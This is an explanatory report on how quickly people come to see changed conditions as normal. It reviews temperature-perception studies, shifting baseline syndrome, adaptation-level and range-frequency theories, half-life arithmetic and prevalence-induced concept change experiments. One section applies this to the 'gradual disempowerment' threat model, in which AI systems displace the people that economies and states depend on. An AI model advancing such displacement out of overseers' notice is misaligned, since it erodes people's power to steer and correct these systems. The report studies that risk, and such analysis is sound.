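# How quickly people come to see changed conditions as normal

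## What it means for a changed condition to become normal

People judge whether something is normal, high or low by comparing it with a reference point, which comes mostly from their past experience. When conditions change and stay changed, the reference point tends to follow, until the new conditions no longer seem unusual. In this report, this process is called renormalization. Psychologists, economists, pollsters, climate scientists and conservation biologists have all tried to find out how fast reference points move, using different methods and for different reasons.

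Weather gives a simple case. March 2026 was the warmest March in 132 years of records for the contiguous United States. NOAA's *Assessing the U.S. Temperature and Precipitation Analysis in March 2026* (2026) put the average temperature at 50.85°F, which is 9.35°F above the twentieth-century average. No month had been more than 9°F above its average before, and the previous record was 8.9°F, set in March 2012. Ten states had their warmest March on record, and in all ten the month was warmer than an average April. A meteorologist quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the month unprecedented.

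Suppose every March in Phoenix through 2036 is as warm as March 2026, and so just as far above the twentieth-century average. In 2027 people would still talk about the warmth. By the early 2030s, someone who had moved there a few years earlier would have known no other kind of March in the city, and a lifelong resident would have to think back some years to remember a cooler one. At some point in those years, people would stop mentioning the warmth.

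In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated roughly how long unusual temperatures take to seem normal. They counted Twitter posts about the weather and found that unusual temperatures stopped drawing extra comment after about five years of repetition, apparently because people compared the weather with that of two to eight years before. Their main estimates come from cold spells in cold weeks and from humid heat, so a dry, warm March in Arizona illustrates the process but isn't one of the cases they measured.

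### Four responses that can fade separately

When people "got used to" the warm March, any of four responses to it may have changed. People notice a condition when it catches their attention and they remark on it. They are bothered by it when it worsens their mood or their satisfaction with life. They think it risky when they expect harm from it, with some probability and severity. They accept it when they regard it as permissible, or at least stop resisting it and arrange their lives around it.

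These responses need not change at the same time. Someone who rents a flat beside a motorway may stop noticing the traffic within weeks, sleep badly for years, never change their mind about what exhaust does to lungs, and never sign a petition. Whether that person has adapted depends on which response is meant.

The weather study shows that people can stop remarking on a condition while it still affects them. Moore and colleagues counted posts about the weather and also scored the mood of posts that contained no weather words. Extreme temperatures made that mood more negative, and still did so after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped talking about them. People could have stopped commenting because they had coped (by buying air conditioners, say, so that the heat did them less harm) or because the heat no longer surprised them. The persistent bad mood favours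 the second explanation. Mood is a limited measure of harm, and finding no sign of recovery doesn't prove that nobody recovered, but the result is enough to show that silence isn't proof of comfort. Frances Moore, the lead researcher, told Kerlin (2019), who covered the study for Moore's university, that there is "a risk that we'll quickly normalize conditions we don't want to normalize".

"Normal" can mean usual or proper. Noticing relates to the first sense and acceptance to the second. Acceptance can be willing or unwilling. For example, a customer who uses the automated phone line because the branch has closed accepts the arrangement in conduct but may still hate it. Perceived risk differs from both because it can fall for good reasons. A person who has used a new machine for five years without an accident has some evidence about its safety. Their lower fear could reflect that evidence,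 familiarity, or both, and the drop alone does not show how much each contributed.

No single kind of evidence covers all four responses. Two survey designs come up repeatedly. A panel survey questions the same people several times, while a repeated cross-section asks a new sample the same question each time.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers record | Response it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | Judgments of stimuli that change in steps or repeat | The reference point itself; sometimes noticing |
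| Social media records | How many posts mention a condition, and the mood of posts | Noticing; being bothered |
| Panel surveys of life satisfaction | The same people's ratings before and after an event | Being bothered |
| Panel surveys during COVID-19 | The same people's estimates of their danger | Thinking it risky |
| Repeated opinion polls | Fresh samples' answers to one question | Any of the four, depending on the wording |
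| Court rulings | What judges treat as a reasonable expectation | Acceptance, by an institution |
| Usage logs | Which tasks people hand to a system | Acceptance, in conduct |

The table leaves out theories of the reference point because they specify only what people compare the present with. Predicting people's comments, fears or complaints from these theories requires a further assumption. Opinion polls need the most careful interpretation. People may say they are "concerned" about a technology because they fear harm or because they dislike it, so a fall in reported concern could mean that either has faded.

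### How researchers express speed

Some studies report a half-life, the time in which half of an initial reaction disappears. If the first warm March in a city produces 1,000 extra posts and the half-life is two years, the same weather produces 500 extra posts after two years, 250 after four and 125 after six. This calculation assumes that the reaction shrinks by the same proportion in each period. The half-life also describes only the part of the reaction that fades. If someone's life satisfaction drops by two points after a bad event and eventually recovers by one and a half, the half-life measures how quickly those one and a half points return. The half-life can be short even when the permanent effect is large, so the lasting loss of half a point needs a separate number.

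Other studies report a window of remembered years, the stretch of the past that people use for comparison. Suppose people compare this March with the average of the previous five, and March becomes five degrees warmer for good. In the first year the surprise is five degrees. A year later one of the five remembered Marches is a warm one, so the surprise is four degrees, and after five years it is gone. With a half-life, the surprise would keep halving without ever reaching zero. Institutions also choose windows. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* describes how a British conservation agency set restoration goals in 2012 for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea, using the previous ten years of data, although historical records showed vast changes since the early nineteenth century.

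Laboratory studies often count exposures instead, since a participant may see hundreds of stimuli in an hour. Converting exposures into years requires knowing how often people meet the condition outside the laboratory. A warm March comes at most once a year, while an office worker may read AI-written text several times in a morning. If twenty exposures were enough to make something ordinary, warm Marches would take at least twenty years to become ordinary and AI-written text perhaps a week.

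Field data rarely show whether a changed condition comes to seem normal because time has passed or because people have experienced it repeatedly. In the weather study, a county's third week of January comes once a year, so five years of unusual temperatures in that week are also five repetitions. Anyone applying the five-year figure to AI has to choose between five years and five repetitions, and the choice changes the answer by orders of magnitude.

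### A person's reference point and a generation's

A population can lose its sense of change even if no individual's reference point moves. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this among his colleagues. Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks it found at the start of its career as the natural state and measured decline from there, so a long collapse looked to each generation like a modest decline. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. Later writers use the term for both this process, which they call generational amnesia, and personal amnesia, in which an individual's sense of what has changed no longer matches the record.

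The generational effect has wide support, but the evidence is mostly coarse. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies that compared how people of different ages perceive their environment. Of the 77 measures, 64 showed a clear direction, and in 55 of those 64 older people held the higher baseline. This count ignores effect size and statistical significance. About four in five measures came from people who live off the resource, such as fishers and farmers. Where studies reported effect sizes, they varied widely. Among Italian fishers, the youngest generation named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did, while other studies found almost no difference between ages. Soga and Gaston could not calculate an overall effect size, and they leave the pace of the shift for further research.

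Their result still seems to count against a fast personal shift. If everyone's reference point caught up with the present within a few years, a fisher of sixty and a fisher of twenty-five would have the same one, and no gap between ages would appear. Some of the gap may arise because part of the literature asks people how much change they have seen, and older people have had longer to see it. A more interesting possibility is that both findings are right, but about different responses. An old fisher may recall, when a researcher asks, that the catch used to be bigger, yet not remark on today's catch from month to month, because unprompted comments follow recent experience.

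Here, normalization means a shift within individuals rather than the replacement of one generation by another. Moore and colleagues observe that the normalization they measured ran much faster than generational turnover, and with AI only the shift within individuals has had time to happen. Chatbots that could hold a general conversation reached a mass public in late 2022, so nearly every adult who now forms a view about them remembers the world without them. If the public has already stopped remarking on some uses, it is because individuals have changed. Over several decades the two processes would mix, and repeated cross-sectional surveys could not separate them because each new sample also includes new birth cohorts. Panel surveys can separate them because they follow the same people.

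### Why the speed matters for AI

One prominent argument about the long-run danger of AI describes a loss that happens without any single large step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. The paper treats the second reason as the more important one in the economy and perhaps in the state. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. If AI systems come to do most of this work more cheaply, the need for people will disappear, and people will lose much of their power to steer. The paper compares a government living off taxes on AI profits to an oil state, which has less reason to listen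 to citizens because it can do without their taxes.

Politicians might look to AI for advice on which laws to pass, then on how to write them, and eventually on what the law is. Each step is an act of AI delegation, which means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise have handled. Firms that keep close human oversight lose ground to firms that drop it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, says that "each delegation seems rational in isolation". *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that such decisions can accumulate into social norms, so the human standard people might use to judge AI also changes.

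Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the handovers and stop them, and answer "not necessarily", because the systems reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, which then permit more replacement. That argument would hold even if the public remembered perfectly how things used to be. Renormalization supplies a separate reason: if people's reference point keeps up with the handovers, they may never meet a change large enough to object to. This is an inference from research on reference points, not a claim of the paper, though Kulveit and colleagues come close to it when they remark that economic growth could mask the shift in power and that many social systems have no outside reference points for measuring how well they serve people.

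Whether people come to see a changed condition as normal depends on how fast it changes and how far back they look for comparison. As a hypothetical example, suppose residents of a city object once the share of benefit claims decided by software is ten percentage points above the share they consider normal. They would protest a jump from zero to fifty percent in one year. If the share instead rose by two points a year and people compared it with the share four years earlier, the gap would never exceed eight points, and software would decide half of all claims after twenty-five years without objection. If they compared it with the share ten years earlier, they would object in the fifth year, when software decided only one claim in ten. If the share rose by five points a year, even people who compared it with the share four years earlier would object in the second year.

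The example assumes too much in supposing that people object only to departures from what they are used to, and never to the level itself. A claimant whom the software wrongly refuses has a grievance whatever share of claims it decides. Fixed records also help people notice change. By comparing the warm March with a twentieth-century average, climatologists can still see that it is warm after everybody else has stopped mentioning it. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar records for AI, including its share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. People can also become more alert to a problem over time. Kulveit and colleagues note that society has slowly become more aware of spam and of addiction to social media, and they expect people to develop similar "antibodies" to the risks of AI, though perhaps too late.

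People may also stop worrying because they have learned that there was little to worry about. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) considers how standards might slip inside AI companies, and suggests comparing successive versions of a company's published safety rules to distinguish slipping standards from learning. Slipping standards should show up as looser language, and learning as qualified or stricter thresholds. The paper presents its contribution as conceptual, and nobody has an equally neat test for public opinion.

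The gradual scenarios are disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes two of them, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which small harms build up until a triggering event causes collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "disempowerment" for cases where people have permanently lost any realistic means of revising the arrangements, and says that dependence or temporary delegation is not enough. On that definition, a public that notices a change ten years late has lost little if it can still reverse it. How quickly people come to see handovers as normal matters most when the handovers also remove the means of undoing them.

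## Theories of how the reference point moves

Harry Helson (1898–1977), an American psychologist, was one of the first to write down a formula for the reference point. He started from colour vision, where someone sitting under a reddish lamp soon sees white paper as white again. He set out the general theory in papers of 1947 and 1948 and in a 1964 book, *Adaptation-Level Theory*. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces how the idea passed from colour vision into general psychology and eventually into economics.

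### Helson's adaptation level

Helson held that people judge a thing by how far it is from what currently seems neutral to them, such as a weight that feels neither heavy nor light. He called this neutral value the adaptation level. Study Psychology Online's *Methods of adaptation level* (2014), a page of student notes, describes the procedure in his 1947 paper. Participants lifted two weights in succession and placed the second in one of nine categories, from "very, very light" to "very, very heavy". The experimenter told them to judge each weight "as it is and not as you think it should be", but never told them what "medium" meant, so the weight a person called medium showed their neutral point.

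Helson thought that three kinds of stimuli determine the neutral point: the focal stimulus (the thing the person is judging), the background stimuli around it, and residual stimuli, which cover everything the experimenter doesn't control and above all past experience. *Bezugssystemtheorie, quantitative* (1976), an entry in a German dictionary of psychology, gives the formula. Without its constant of proportionality, it is:

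A = F^p × B^q × R^r, where p + q + r = 1

A is the adaptation level; F, B and R are the strengths of the focal, background and residual stimuli; and the exponents are their weights. The result is a weighted geometric mean, an average based on ratios. The geometric mean of 50 and 200 is 100, because 100 is twice 50 and half of 200. Helson used this kind of mean because he assumed sensation grows with the logarithm of physical strength.

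A modern version of the weight experiment supplies numbers for an example. *bayes4psy*, a paper on a statistics package, describes blindfolded participants who judged film canisters filled with metal balls. The light set ran from 45 to 85 grams, the medium set from 95 to 135, and the heavy set from 145 to 185. Suppose Anna has just spent ten rounds on the light set and Ben ten rounds on the heavy set, and each now lifts the 115-gram canister from the medium set. The focal stimulus is 115 grams for both. The background is the medium set, with a geometric mean of 114 grams. The residual stimulus is about 63 grams for Anna and 164 for Ben. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which are invented for the example, the formula gives:

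- Anna: 115^0.3 × 114^0.3 × 63^0.4 ≈ 90 grams
- Ben: 115^0.3 × 114^0.3 × 164^0.4 ≈ 132 grams

The dictionary entry also gives an equation for converting these levels into judgments. On a nine-point scale with 5 as "medium", the rating is 5 + K × log₁₀(F/A), where K is estimated from the data. If K is 10, Anna rates the canister 6.1, or "medium heavy", and Ben rates the same canister 4.4, or "medium light".

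If Anna keeps lifting canisters from the medium set, the light set will make up less and less of her past experience, and her residual value will rise towards 114 grams. Because the weights add up to 1, her neutral point must end up there too. This is how Helson's theory describes renormalization, in which a condition that stays constant for long enough becomes neutral.

The formula doesn't contain time, however, so it would be the same whether Anna took ten minutes or ten years to adjust. Helson thought that recent stimuli count for more than old ones, as *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* notes, but researchers have to find the weights by fitting them to judgments people have already made. Cox, in *Psycho-Physical Research and Map Reading Analysis*, applied the theory to maps in the 1970s and found that different legends changed how large readers thought the same circles were.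 He couldn't settle how much each kind of stimulus contributed, and called the role of past experience "an especially bothersome problem".

The psychologist S. S. Stevens raised a more basic objection in 1958, arguing that some of Helson's evidence showed people changing their labels rather than their perceptions. People may call one man a tall jockey and a taller man a short basketball player without misperceiving either one's height. Someone who calls a warm March "normal" might likewise mean only that such Marches are now common, and feel the heat as much as ever. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, a review of research on how feelings fade, take the objection seriously and cite an experiment that partly answers it. Krupat (1974) found that people with earlier exposure to threat rated a situation as less threatening and also had lower skin conductance, which rises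 with alarm, so in that case at least, more than their labels had changed.

### From weights to happiness

Brickman and Campbell (1971) applied Helson's theory to happiness in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, a chapter in a volume on the theory. They proposed that people judge their lives against what they are used to. A lasting improvement raises that standard, so the pleasure fades and only a further improvement can bring it back. They compared this to walking on a treadmill and staying in the same place, and the effect became known as the "hedonic treadmill".

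Frederick and Loewenstein write the idea as u = f(X − A), where u is how good or bad a person feels, X is the person's present condition, and A is the adaptation level. The function f rises with the gap between X and A and is zero when they are equal. Suppose someone's salary rises from $30,000 to $40,000. At first the gap is $10,000 and the person is pleased. Once the person is used to earning $40,000, the gap is zero and the pleasure is gone. Disappointment after a pay cut fades in the same way.

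In its strict form, the hedonic treadmill theory implies that nothing can make people lastingly happier. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006) proposes several amendments, including that people return to a level of happiness that isn't neutral and differs from person to person. Panel surveys have since tested how fully people return to that level.

Frederick and Loewenstein make a simpler objection: some experiences are good or bad whatever came before them. An average pizza can taste good to someone who eats pizza every week. They suggest adding a constant, so that u = c + f(X − A), where c is how pleasant or unpleasant the thing is when it is exactly what the person expects. This may not be enough, since the formula still implies that one sufficiently wonderful pizza could make ordinary pizza unpleasant. *Is Happiness Relative?* gives a reason why c would not be zero. Contentment depends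 largely on comparing life with a standard, but how people feel also depends on whether they meet innate needs, which don't adjust to every condition.

The constant might explain why the weather study found that extreme temperatures kept worsening people's mood after people had stopped mentioning them. Comments may depend on the gap between this year's temperatures and those of remembered years, which shrinks over time, while part of the discomfort depends on the temperature itself, even if people judge the heat accurately.

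### A shifted standard and a dulled response

A person's reaction to a condition can weaken because their neutral point has moved or because they respond less to everything of that kind. Frederick and Loewenstein call the first a shifting adaptation level and the second desensitization, and illustrate the difference with a prisoner in a seven-foot cell.

A new prisoner in a seven-foot cell compares it with freedom. He is miserable, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better, because both are so far from what he is used to. If his standard shifts, the seven-foot cell becomes neutral, so he is less miserable but cares a good deal about getting the nine-foot cell. If his response is dulled instead, he is also less miserable, but he does not care about the larger cell. Frederick and Loewenstein compare this dulling to the calluses of a commercial fisherman, which protect his hands from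 the nets but also make it harder for him to tell good silk from bad.

The prisoner's growing interest in the larger cell depends on the shape of f. Frederick and Loewenstein use the curve from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. This curve is steepest near the reference point. If f were a straight line, a shift in the prisoner's standard would not change his interest in the extra two feet. A dulled response would reduce that interest with either shape.

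Complaints fall both when people's standard shifts and when people become less sensitive to change, so a researcher has to see how they react when conditions change again. Suppose the residents of a town have stopped complaining about the software that answers the council's phones, and the council then lets software decide who gets housing. If the residents' standard has shifted, they should react to the second change about as strongly as they would have at the start, but if they have become dulled to automation in general, they should react less. The distinction therefore matters more for a long series of changes than for a single one.

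### Parducci's range-frequency theory

The psychologist Allen Parducci denied that a single average could summarize the past. In his range-frequency theory, a judgment is a compromise between where the stimulus lies between the lowest and highest values in the person's context (its range position) and how many of the other values it exceeds (its rank).

Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the difference between judging by range and judging by rank with a travelling salesman who earns $0, $95, $100, $100 and then $90 on his first five days. The $90 day is good by range, because it is well above the $50 midpoint between his worst and best days, but poor by rank, because he earned more on three of the other four days.

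A second salesman makes the disagreement with Helson plain. Suppose he earns $55, $65, $75, $100 and then $90. Both men have averaged $77, so a theory in which only the average matters predicts that both will be equally pleased with $90. (The comparison has to use the ordinary average. A single day of $0 makes a geometric mean zero, which is awkward for any theory of conditions that start from nothing.) Range-frequency theory predicts a difference:

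| | Range position of $90 (0 = worst, 1 = best) | Rank of $90 (0 = worst, 1 = best) | Judgment if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| First salesman | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Second salesman | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The second man should be noticeably happier with the same money. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* draws a similar contrast for a perceptual task. If only the average sets the adaptation level, two contexts with the same average but different spreads should produce the same judgments.

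For conditions that change and stay changed, the main practical difference between Helson's and Parducci's theories is how they treat extremes. In Helson's theory, a single extreme experience is diluted as others accumulate, whereas in Parducci's it stretches the range for as long as it remains in the person's context. Parducci cited the memoirs of Russians who lost their fortunes in 1917 and apparently still judged their circumstances by their former wealth decades later. He supposed that very old experiences eventually drop out of the context, but didn't specify how quickly. Laboratory evidence is less tidy, because Sarris (1967) found that extreme weights moved the neutral point less than Helson's formula predicts.

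### An updating rule and its half-life

Economists and psychologists who needed a speed used a simple rule in which the reference point moves each year by a fixed fraction of its distance from current conditions. In Frederick and Loewenstein's version:

new reference = old reference + a × (last year's conditions − old reference)

The fraction a lies between 0 and 1. If a is 1, people compare this year only with last year. If a is 0, their reference point never moves.

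The half-life follows in a few steps. Suppose conditions change once, by an amount D, and then stay put. Call the distance between conditions and the reference point the gap, so that the gap starts at D. Each year the reference point covers a fraction a of the gap, which leaves a fraction 1 − a. After t years the gap is D × (1 − a)^t. The half-life h is the time at which this equals half of D:

(1 − a)^h = 1/2, so h = ln 2 / −ln(1 − a)

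For a = 0.2, the gap between actual conditions and the reference point halves in 0.693 / 0.223, or about 3.1 years. If March becomes five degrees warmer permanently, the gap is 4 degrees after one year, 3.2 after two, 2.56 after three and 2.05 after four, so it falls below 2.5 degrees just after the third year.

| Fraction a per year | Half-life in years | Years until 90% of the gap has gone |
|---|---|---|
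| 0.05 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 21.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Applied year after year, the rule makes the reference point a weighted average of all past conditions, with each year's weight equal to 1 − a times the weight of the year after it. With a = 0.2, last year has a weight of 20%, the year before 16%, the year before that 12.8%, and all years more than ten years back about 11% combined. Researchers can also estimate the weights instead of assuming this smooth decline, as Moore and colleagues did using tweets.

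When conditions change steadily instead of jumping once, the gap grows towards the yearly change divided by a, the size at which the reference point would move as fast as conditions do. In the earlier example, a city's residents object once software decides ten percentage points more benefit claims than they consider normal. If that share rises by two points a year and a = 0.2, the gap approaches ten points but never reaches it, so nobody objects. If a = 0.1, the gap would approach twenty points, and residents would object in the seventh year. If a = 0.2 but the share rises by three points a year, they would object in the fifth.

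### What the theories leave to measurement

In the city example, halving a leads to a protest that would otherwise never happen, but no theory gives the value of a. Frederick and Loewenstein note that neither Helson nor Parducci made time an explicit part of his model. The updating rule does include time, but researchers have to estimate a from data. They may need more than one value. Strahilevitz and Loewenstein (1998) proposed that people adapt faster to improvements than to deteriorations, which would require a higher value of a for gains than for losses.

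Existing estimates suggest that the speed varies a great deal with the subject. Bernard van Praag, a Dutch economist, asked people which incomes they would call insufficient and sufficient, and treated the midpoint as their reference income. From British data he estimated that this reference income depended 16% on last year's income, 75% on this year's and 9% on next year's. On those figures, most of a pay rise enters the reference income within the year. The 9% shows that people also adapt to what they expect, which the simple rule leaves out. Frederick and Loewenstein report that van Praag thought the 9% was almost certainly too low, because he had to use people's actual later income in place of what they had expected.

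It is also unclear which experiences affect the reference point. Brown (1953) found that earlier weights influenced people's judgments much more when these looked like ordinary laboratory weights than when they were metal trays of the same mass. So people may keep separate standards for things they see as different in kind, and a theory of averages doesn't explain which things they group together. They may also hold several standards for the same thing. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a woman who earned $20,000 for six years, then $50,000 for two, and now earns $40,000. She may feel well paid when she thinks of her early years and badly paid when she thinks of last year, and a single reference point between the two would describe neither feeling. The old fisher who remembers bigger catches when a researcher asks, but doesn't remark on today's, could be using two standards.

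Sometimes the reaction doesn't fade. Weinstein (1982) interviewed residents near a new highway four months after it opened and again a year later. Their irritation with the noise hadn't changed, and the share who said they would never be able to adjust had risen from 30% to 52%. He also interviewed two other groups of residents once each, one at four months and the other at sixteen. Fewer than a third of the first group mentioned the noise, unprompted, as something they disliked about the neighbourhood, compared with more than half of the second. No value of a between 0 and 1 can reproduce that increase, because under the updating rule the gap left by a constant condition never grows.

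## Laboratory experiments on shifting judgment and gradual change

In a laboratory, researchers control what people see, in what order and how often, so they can change the earlier experience against which someone judges the present and keep everything else the same. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) used this control to study what happens to a category, such as "blue" or "threatening", when examples of it become rare. They found that people widen the category to include cases they had earlier left out, so the thing seems less rare than it has become.

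### When examples become rare

In the basic experiment, 21 Harvard students judged 1,000 coloured dots ranging from very purple to very blue. Each dot appeared for half a second, and the student then pressed a key for "blue" or "not blue". For some students, half the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum throughout. For the others, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, fell to 40%, 28% and 16% for 50 dots each, and stayed at 6% (about 39 dots) for the last 650.

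Students whose mix of dots never changed judged the last 200 dots the same way as the first 200. Students whose mix did change called more of the last dots blue, including shades they had rejected at the start. Levari and colleagues plot two curves showing how often students called each shade blue early and late in the session, but don't give the size of the shift in shades or percentage points. In the follow-up experiments, the curves differ in the middle of the spectrum, where the colour is ambiguous.

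| What people judged | People analysed | Trials | What changed | What happened to the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 21 | 1,000 | Blue fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| Dots, after a warning | 39 | 1,000 | The same | Widened |
| Dots, with instructions or a prize | 91 | 800 | The same | Widened |
| Dots, with a gradual or sudden cut | 37 | 800 | The same, in steps or at once | Widened about equally |
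| Dots | 22 | 1,000 | Blue rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| Faces, threatening or not | 48 | 800 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| Research proposals, to approve or reject | 84 | 240 | Unethical proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Widened |

For the face task, the researchers blended the computer-generated faces that other people had rated most and least threatening into a series of 60. As threatening faces became rare, students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. For the ethics task, students acted as members of a review board and judged proposals that online raters had already scored. The proposals ranged from listing cities one would like to visit to licking frozen human faeces. In one ambiguous proposal, participants would receive a plant described as a remedy for itching that in fact causes it. Students who saw fewer and fewer plainly unethical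 proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones.

In one experiment, students' idea of blue widened even though the researchers had told them that blue dots would become less common. In another, the researchers asked some students to answer consistently if they saw the same dot again. They gave a further group the same instruction and promised $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. Both groups still shifted. Compared with giving no instruction, the shift on the researchers' regression measure was about 27% larger with the instruction alone and about 30% smaller with the instruction and the prize. The prize may have helped a little, but a small chance of winning $10 is a weak test of what people could do with a strong reason to keep their standard fixed.

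When a bad thing becomes rare, people's standards tighten. Levari and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why most people think the world is getting worse despite large falls in poverty, illiteracy and violence. Only one of their seven experiments tested the opposite case, in which examples become more common, as they do when conditions worsen. When blue dots rose from 6% to 50% of the dots shown, students stopped calling some of the middling shades blue. Similarly, residents of a city with a growing number of scorching days might stop counting a merely hot day as hot. The experiment had 22 participants, and its coefficient was about two-thirds the size of the one in the basic experiment.

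### Why the category moves

Range-frequency theory, in which a judgment combines a stimulus's position in the range with its rank, predicts this pattern. If the shades are numbered from 0 (most purple) to 100 (most blue), shade 45 is bluer than 45% of the dots a student sees when half of them come from the blue half. When only 6% do, it is bluer than about 85%. Its position in the range stays at 0.45 because very blue dots still appear occasionally. If position and rank count equally, the shade's score rises from 0.45 to 0.65, and a student who still calls everything above 0.5 blue will now call it blue.

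Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a test of this explanation that Levari published in 2022. As he made a category rarer, he also stretched its range so that the ambiguous cases kept the same relative position, and the effect shrank or disappeared. That result is harder to explain with Helson's adaptation level, which is an average. Albrecht and Spektor add that the explanation Levari tested can also explain why warnings fail, because people compare stimuli with recent ones automatically.

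Work on the dots also addresses Stevens's objection that people may change their labels while seeing the same thing as before. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025), a conference abstract, reports two experiments that reproduced the colour shift, followed by a task in which people judged how similar shades were without naming any colour. When 90% of the shades came from one category, the perceived similarities changed too, so some of the shift is probably a change in how the colours look. The abstract also reports that range-frequency theory and a rival model, in which people keep adjusting the threshold for saying "yes", can both predict the size of the shift and how it develops over time, so the shift alone doesn't show which mechanism causes it.

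### Feedback reverses the shift

Psychologists had known for decades that people tend to miss rare things. In a simulated baggage check, people looking for guns and knives in X-ray images missed a much larger share of them when they appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in half. People searching for rare weapons become more reluctant to say that they have seen one, which is the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found.

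Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced much of the disagreement to whether people learn that they were right or wrong. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. In both runs, the share of blue dots fell unannounced from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Without feedback, people widened what they counted as blue, as in the earlier experiments, but with feedback they narrowed it.

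A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a participant mistakenly calls 10% of the purple dots blue and misses 10% of the blue ones. If 100 of 200 dots are blue, she makes ten mistakes of each kind. If only 20 are blue, she calls 18 purple dots blue and misses two blue ones. If the computer corrects her, she will learn that nearly all her errors come from saying "blue" too often, and she will say it less. Without correction, she can notice only that she now says "blue" on 18% of trials instead of half, and she may conclude that she has become too strict.

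Lyu and colleagues proposed that people watch either their errors or their answers, an account that fits both sets of results. They also found that people who did the run with feedback first carried their stricter standard into the run without it. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes instead of colours, people who had received feedback first didn't widen the category at all.

This limits what we can learn about public opinion from the dot experiments. People get feedback on some judgments, such as whether an engine noise meant trouble, but others, such as whether a given amount of surveillance is excessive, may have no correct answer. The experiments without feedback are a better guide to the second kind, but people hear others' opinions on those questions, and none of these tasks let participants talk to one another.

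### How general the effect is

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) review earlier work in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* and conclude that people widen a rare category most reliably when they don't know how common it is, get no feedback and have no clear standard for deciding. Colour judgments meet these conditions. Results are mixed when people judge whether two photographs show the same person, a question with a definite answer. One team found a shift towards saying "yes", another found a small one, and a third found none.

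One experiment used images of white blood cells. Participants had to pick out blast cells, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia, and the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% after 120 images. With feedback, 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals both became more reluctant to report a blast cell, the professionals less so. Without feedback, neither group changed its standard significantly, although the average moved slightly toward counting more cells as blast cells in three of the four subgroups. The clear widening seen with purple dots was not detected here, but the fall to 20% was milder than the fall to 6% used with the dots, and with so few people a small effect would be easy to miss.

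Studies of social categories have produced effects of uncertain size. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, repeated the design of the ethics task with 138 students in Germany, who judged 240 short descriptions, such as one of a person who "has few social contacts and tends to withdraw". As descriptions of clear illness became rare, students grew more likely to see illness in the remaining ones. The effect was small (p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated that a study of this size had only a 65% chance of detecting it.

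Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022) reported that young women who were shown more and more thin bodies became more likely to judge other women's bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, a group that repeats published psychology experiments, reran the study with 201 women, compared with 419 in the original, and didn't find the effect. The group blames the study's design, which showed women few of the bodies whose classification was easiest to shift. Those bodies had a body mass index of roughly 23 to 32 and made up five of the 30 heavier images, and only 6% of the images in the later part of the session came from that heavier set. If the program drew evenly from the set, each woman saw four or five of these bodies in her last 450 trials. Clearer Thinking therefore doesn't treat its result as strong evidence against the effect, but the same flaw weakens the original study as evidence for it.

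In the body-size research, the shift seems to occur when people judge women's bodies but not when they judge men's. Albrecht and Spektor therefore doubt that it comes from a general response to frequencies, which would affect both judgments. What people have absorbed from the media about women's bodies may determine whether a standard moves. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare, to see whether simple learning would reproduce the effect. The network erred in the opposite direction, correctly identifying only 61% of the rare items and almost never applying the rare label by mistake. They conclude that simple sequential learning isn't enough to produce the effect. But the network learned from correct labels, so it is more comparable to Lyu and colleagues' participants who received feedback, and they also erred in that direction.

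*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) found smaller shifts in older people than in younger adults on the colour and ethics tasks. In the paper's computer model, part of the gap comes from older people's tendency to repeat their previous answer. If this holds outside the laboratory, estimates from students would overstate how fast categories shift in the whole population.

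The original colour result could use more independent checks. In March 2026, a researcher posted on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that collects requests for replications. He reported that he had reproduced the first experiment's results, but that a student he supervised had failed to replicate it with online participants, and he was looking for partners to try again. Lyu and colleagues did find the shift online, so the online setting alone can't explain the failure.

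### Gradual and sudden change

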